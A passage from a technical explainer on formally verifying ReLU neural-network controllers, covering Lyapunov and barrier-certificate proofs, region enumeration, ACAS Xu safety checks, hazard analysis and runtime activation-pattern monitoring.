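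Samanipour and Poonawala's program also searches for V. It chooses the output weights by convex optimisation, then adds units that split the pieces where V still fails to decrease. In one example, a standard controller moves a mass on a spring with a force of at most 4 newtons. The controller has only three laws: full force one way, full force the other way, and in between a weighted sum of the mass's position, speed and accumulated position error. The proof took about half a minute and needed 926 pieces. Another example has four state variables and two laws, and its proof has 160 pieces. An engineer could explain either system to an operator in a sentence or two without mentioning the pieces of the proof.

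The search is not guaranteed to finish, and Samanipour and Poonawala say that it needs improvement before it can handle thousands of regions. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* makes the search easier by building V as the difference of two functions, each the maximum of several linear ones, chosen so that V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The program therefore only has to make V decrease. The method found a Lyapunov function for a ten-state epidemic model in 67 minutes, and a controller with its Lyapunov function for an eight-state version in under eight minutes.

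These proofs apply to ReLU networks fitted to the equations of motion, and the ten-state network had a relative error of about 10%. In early attempts, the true system was stable at the target but the fitted networks often were not, so no Lyapunov function could exist for those networks. Building the true behaviour near the target into the network fixed this.

Yarbrough and colleagues avoid this problem by using the exact nonlinear equations. The slope of V is constant in each of its regions, so only the plant's equations are nonlinear there. Their program calculates an upper bound on the rate at which V changes. If the bound is not negative, the program splits the region and tries again. In one example, a neural network with four layers of 64 units controls a robot arm with two joints. The proof took 53 minutes and used 3,010 regions, while three competing tools failed. The controller uses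 tanh units, so it has no linear regions, and every region in the proof belongs to V.

The program leaves out a box extending 10⁻⁶ in each direction around the target, because rounding errors make the check unreliable there. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A single bad state is enough to refute a false candidate, but nobody knows an efficient way to confirm every true one. Given the corners of all the regions, checking that V is positive is easy, so the hard part of that check is finding the regions.

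### Proving that the machine stays out of danger

Sometimes it is enough to know that a machine never enters a dangerous state, wherever it ends up. A barrier certificate is a function h that is positive at all the starting states and negative at all the unsafe ones. If no trajectory can cross from positive to negative values, the machine is safe. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, use a ReLU network for h, so h = wᵀx + b in each region. They prove that no trajectory crosses if and only if

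wᵀf(x) ≥ 0

wherever h is zero, where f(x) is the velocity of the system.

Only the regions along the surface h = 0 matter. The program repeatedly halves the line between one starting state and one unsafe state until it finds the surface, then follows the surface from region to region. In one example with two state variables and 192 units, it needed 348 regions. By the rule of thumb Nⁿ/n!, where N is the number of units and n the number of state variables, the whole network has about 18,000.

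Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates. They proved 17 correct and refuted the other seven, whereas an earlier method could confirm only five. A system can be safe even if its certificate is refuted. In their six-state example, every trajectory heads straight for zero and away from the unsafe states, yet two of the four certificates were wrong. Listing the regions took most of the time. The largest case, with 15,558 regions, took five and a half hours, including more than five to list the regions.

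Jouret and colleagues use the controller's own regions to check whether the state stays within a chosen set. An analyst chooses a flat-sided set of allowed states, and the program checks whether the velocity on its border ever points outwards. With a linear plant, the velocity is affine in each region, so the program only has to check the corners of the pieces of border that the regions create. In the three-unit example, the range from −1.8 to 1.8 has two border points, and the program checks the velocity only there. The velocity is +1.8 at the left point and −0.2 at the right one, so the state never leaves the range.

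The test is exact for linear plants, but the analyst has to choose a suitable set. For a cart, a rectangle of allowed positions and speeds always fails, because a cart moving right at the right-hand edge will leave the rectangle. The set has to allow less speed near the edges.

The table shows the example with the most regions from each of these studies. The times come from different computers and cover different steps.

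| Study | What it proves | Whose regions | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samanipour and Poonawala | Return to target | Lyapunov function and closed loop | 926 regions, 3 states | 30 seconds |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Return to target | Lyapunov function | 10,868 regions, 3 states | 43 seconds |
| Ren and colleagues | Avoidance of unsafe states | Barrier certificate | 15,558 regions, 3 states | 5.5 hours |
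| Jouret and colleagues | Staying in a chosen set | Controller | 8,120 regions, 8 states | 27 minutes |

The number of states limits these methods more than the number of units. Jouret and colleagues' eight-state example has a controller with only 16 units, while a two-input controller with 512 units gave 1,835 regions. A simulated walking robot has 17 inputs, well beyond any of these examples.

### Searching for unsafe inputs

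A reachability analysis calculates which outputs a set of inputs can lead to, or which inputs lead to a given set of outputs. The second kind is useful when some outputs are forbidden. Suppose the forbidden outputs y are those with Gy ≤ g. In region i, y = Cᵢx + dᵢ, so the inputs that produce a forbidden output satisfy

GCᵢx ≤ g − Gdᵢ.

The inequalities that describe unsafe behavior, together with the region's own inequalities, define a polyhedron. If a linear program finds a point in it, the network is unsafe, and that point is an input that causes the unsafe behavior.

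Vincent and Schwager used this method on four ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. They checked Property 3, which forbids outputs that give "Clear of Conflict" the best of the five scores when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The table compares the method's running time in seconds with those of three other exact methods, each on one processor core. The face-lattice method works through the network layer by layer, and Reluplex and Marabou are general programs for verifying networks.

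| Network | Property 3 | Marching through regions | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,7 | Violated | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| 1,8 | Violated | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| 3,8 | Holds | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| 5,6 | Holds | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

Marching is fast on the two unsafe networks because it can stop at the first unsafe region. On a safe network it has to visit every region, which made it slower than the face-lattice method but still faster than Reluplex and Marabou. Only two networks were unsafe, and both may have had bad inputs that were easy to find. If only one small region were unsafe, marching might not reach it until near the end.

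Newer software has made the marching step much faster. Yarbrough and colleagues listed 39,835 regions of an ACAS Xu network in 8 seconds, while Vincent and Schwager's program took 350 seconds. They also listed 6.4 million regions of a controller with eight inputs and 512 units in under 16 minutes.

Property 3 concerns a single advisory at one moment. A violation doesn't show that the aircraft would collide, since the next advisory might correct the error. To determine whether they would collide, an analyst would have to model the motion of both aircraft over many steps, which multiplies the number of regions.

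### Proofs without a list of regions

The mixed-integer programs described earlier represent each ReLU with an on/off variable, so a solver can do the same analysis without listing regions. It can search for a state where V increases, or for a starting state from which the machine reaches an unsafe state within ten steps. The tropical-geometry study used such a program to find the largest rate of change of V. The program gives the same maximum as checking each region.

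A mixed-integer program handles one question at a time, and a search over ten steps does not cover the eleventh. If V fails in several places, the solver normally returns only one of them, and the analyst has to correct V and run the solver again. By contrast, Yarbrough and colleagues' program found violations in ten of the 16 regions of one candidate and returned a counterexample for each. A list of regions also gives every gain and offset, which an analyst can use later for questions that nobody had in mind when making the list.

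Other methods save time by calculating bounds instead of exact values. The crudest version tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit. In the three-unit controller, when x is between 1 and 2, the first unit's output is between 2 and 3, the second's is 0 and the third's is between 0 and 1. Combining the worst cases puts the command between −4 and 0, although it is −2 throughout. With a command of 0 the state would diverge, so these bounds can't show that the state recovers even from x = 1.5. Better methods track how the units vary together and split the range where the bounds are too loose. If the bounds are still too loose, the analyst can't tell whether the machine is safe.

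Programs that list the regions can be faster than those that do not. For a pendulum with a neural network controller, Yarbrough and colleagues' program, which lists the regions, took 11 seconds, while three tools that do not list them took between five and twelve minutes. The comparison is rough because the tools used Lyapunov functions of different kinds and sizes.

### What a hazard analysis can take from the regions

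Before a machine goes into service, engineers list the ways it could cause harm, and what would prevent each one, in a hazard analysis. A list of a controller's regions can add at least four kinds of finding to this analysis. The calculations are standard, but the connection to human supervision is an inference, and none of the studies above presents it as a procedure.

**Extra stable fixed points.** An analyst can look for stable fixed points, as with the taxiing aircraft, to find where the machine might settle, including places nobody intended. This helps to determine whether a supervisor would notice that it had settled in the wrong place. If the taxiing aircraft settled on the wrong track, no movement would attract the crew's attention, so they would need to watch the sideways distance itself. The region of attraction shows which positions and headings lead to the wrong track, and therefore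 when the crew should take over.

The method finds only states at which the machine stays put. A digital controller could also settle into a repeating cycle, for example of five steps. To find such cycles, the analyst would look for fixed points of five stacked copies of the closed loop, but the stacked system has many more regions than a single copy.

The regions can be used to find gains with the wrong sign. An engineer first writes down how each command should respond to each measurement, for example that the throttle should open further as the car falls further below its target speed. A program then checks the sign of the corresponding entry of K in every region. Suppose training had added the term −20 · max(0, e − 6) to the toy cruise control. The throttle would be 50% open at a shortfall of 6 metres per second but only 20% open at 8. On a steep hill, a car that fell far enough below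 its target speed would lose power and slow down further. A test that checked only whether the throttle was open would miss the problem, because the command is still positive.

This finding shows where a larger error does not bring a stronger correction, contrary to what a supervisor would naturally expect. A wrong sign in one tiny region may have no noticeable effect, so the analyst should add up the change in the command across neighbouring regions with the same fault. Some machines also need responses that look wrong at first. A cyclist who wants to turn left, for instance, briefly steers right.

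**Locally unstable laws.** For a linear plant, the analyst calculates the eigenvalues of A + BKᵢ in each region. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, some small deviations grow for as long as the state stays in that region. In the three-unit example, the eigenvalue is 1 for every x above 1, so a deviation from the fixed point at 2 doubles every 0.69 time units.

The doubling time helps an analyst judge whether a person could step in before it is too late. If a deviation doubles every half second and the crew need three seconds to notice and respond, it will have grown 64-fold by then, and the design shouldn't rely on them. But a state that starts in an unstable region can still recover, as it does from x = 1.9. A machine can also be unstable even when the law in every region is stable, as Carmona and colleagues showed with three-variable systems. The analyst can use the eigenvalues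 to choose which regions to examine, but needs a Lyapunov function or a simulation to determine what happens there.

**Saturated actuators.** An actuator is saturated when its command has reached a limit. If the network includes clipping layers, the saturated regions are those where the command's row of K is zero and its offset equals the limit. If the clipping happens outside the network, a linear program can check whether the command exceeds the limit anywhere in a region. A gauge can show the supervisor how much control the machine has left, so the list of regions is mainly useful for finding where saturation coincides with another problem. In the three-unit example, every state above 1 has both a saturated actuator and an unstable law. The controller cannot push any harder there, so if a disturbance carries the state past 2, only outside help can bring it back.

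An analyst still has to express the findings in terms that a supervisor can use. For each region with a problem, two linear programs per measurement give the lowest and highest values at which the problem can occur. The result might be "only at speeds above 12 metres per second and heading errors above 8 degrees". These ranges usually also include some harmless states, but a person can compare them with instrument readings. The most important findings also depend less on the implementation than the regions do. The three-unit controller kept its fixed points and the limit on its command after the switch to softplus units.

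An analyst can quickly list the regions of some controllers of practical size. In under five seconds, Yarbrough and colleagues listed the 734 regions of a LunarLander controller with 128 units, within the range of inputs they tested. For larger controllers, the analyst could limit the analysis to regions that the machine visited in test runs, but would miss any problems in other regions.

### Warnings about unfamiliar patterns

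Activation patterns can also be used for monitoring while a machine is running. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor for image classifiers. For each class, such as "pedestrian", it stores the patterns that one layer produced on correctly classified training images. It also accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most a chosen number of units. If a new image produces a pattern outside this "comfort zone", the monitor warns that the network's decision has little support in the training data.

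*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) also covers monitors that record each unit's lowest and highest values during training and give a warning when a value falls outside that range. Suppose the recorded states of the three-unit controller all lie between −1.9 and 1.9. At x = 2.1 the state diverges, but a pattern monitor gives no warning because the pattern, 101, is familiar. A range monitor does give a warning, because the third unit's output is 1.1 and never exceeded 0.9 in the recordings. It would also give a warning at x = 1.95, from which the system recovers. Both monitors measure how familiar a situation is, not how dangerous it is.

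*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of such methods, names two open problems. The methods do not specify which layer to monitor, and they offer little help with familiar inputs that the network gets wrong. The second problem corresponds to the controller's silent failure at 2.1.

All three works are about networks that interpret images or other sensor data, and a controller for a fast robot would be harder to monitor. The simulated cheetah's controller rarely used the same law twice, so a monitor that accepted only exact matches would probably give warnings almost continuously during normal running. Accepting similar patterns would reduce the warnings, but the number of accepted patterns grows quickly as more units are allowed to differ. With 128 units, 8,257 conceivable patterns differ from a given one in at most two units, and some of those that occur could be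 dangerous. A controller also has no classes to give each pattern a context, so an engineer would have to define some, such as phases of the gait.

Such a warning indicates to a supervisor that the situation is unusual, but not what the machine will do next. Engineers would therefore have to decide in advance how the machine should respond, for example by slowing down or switching to a simpler controller they have already proved safe.
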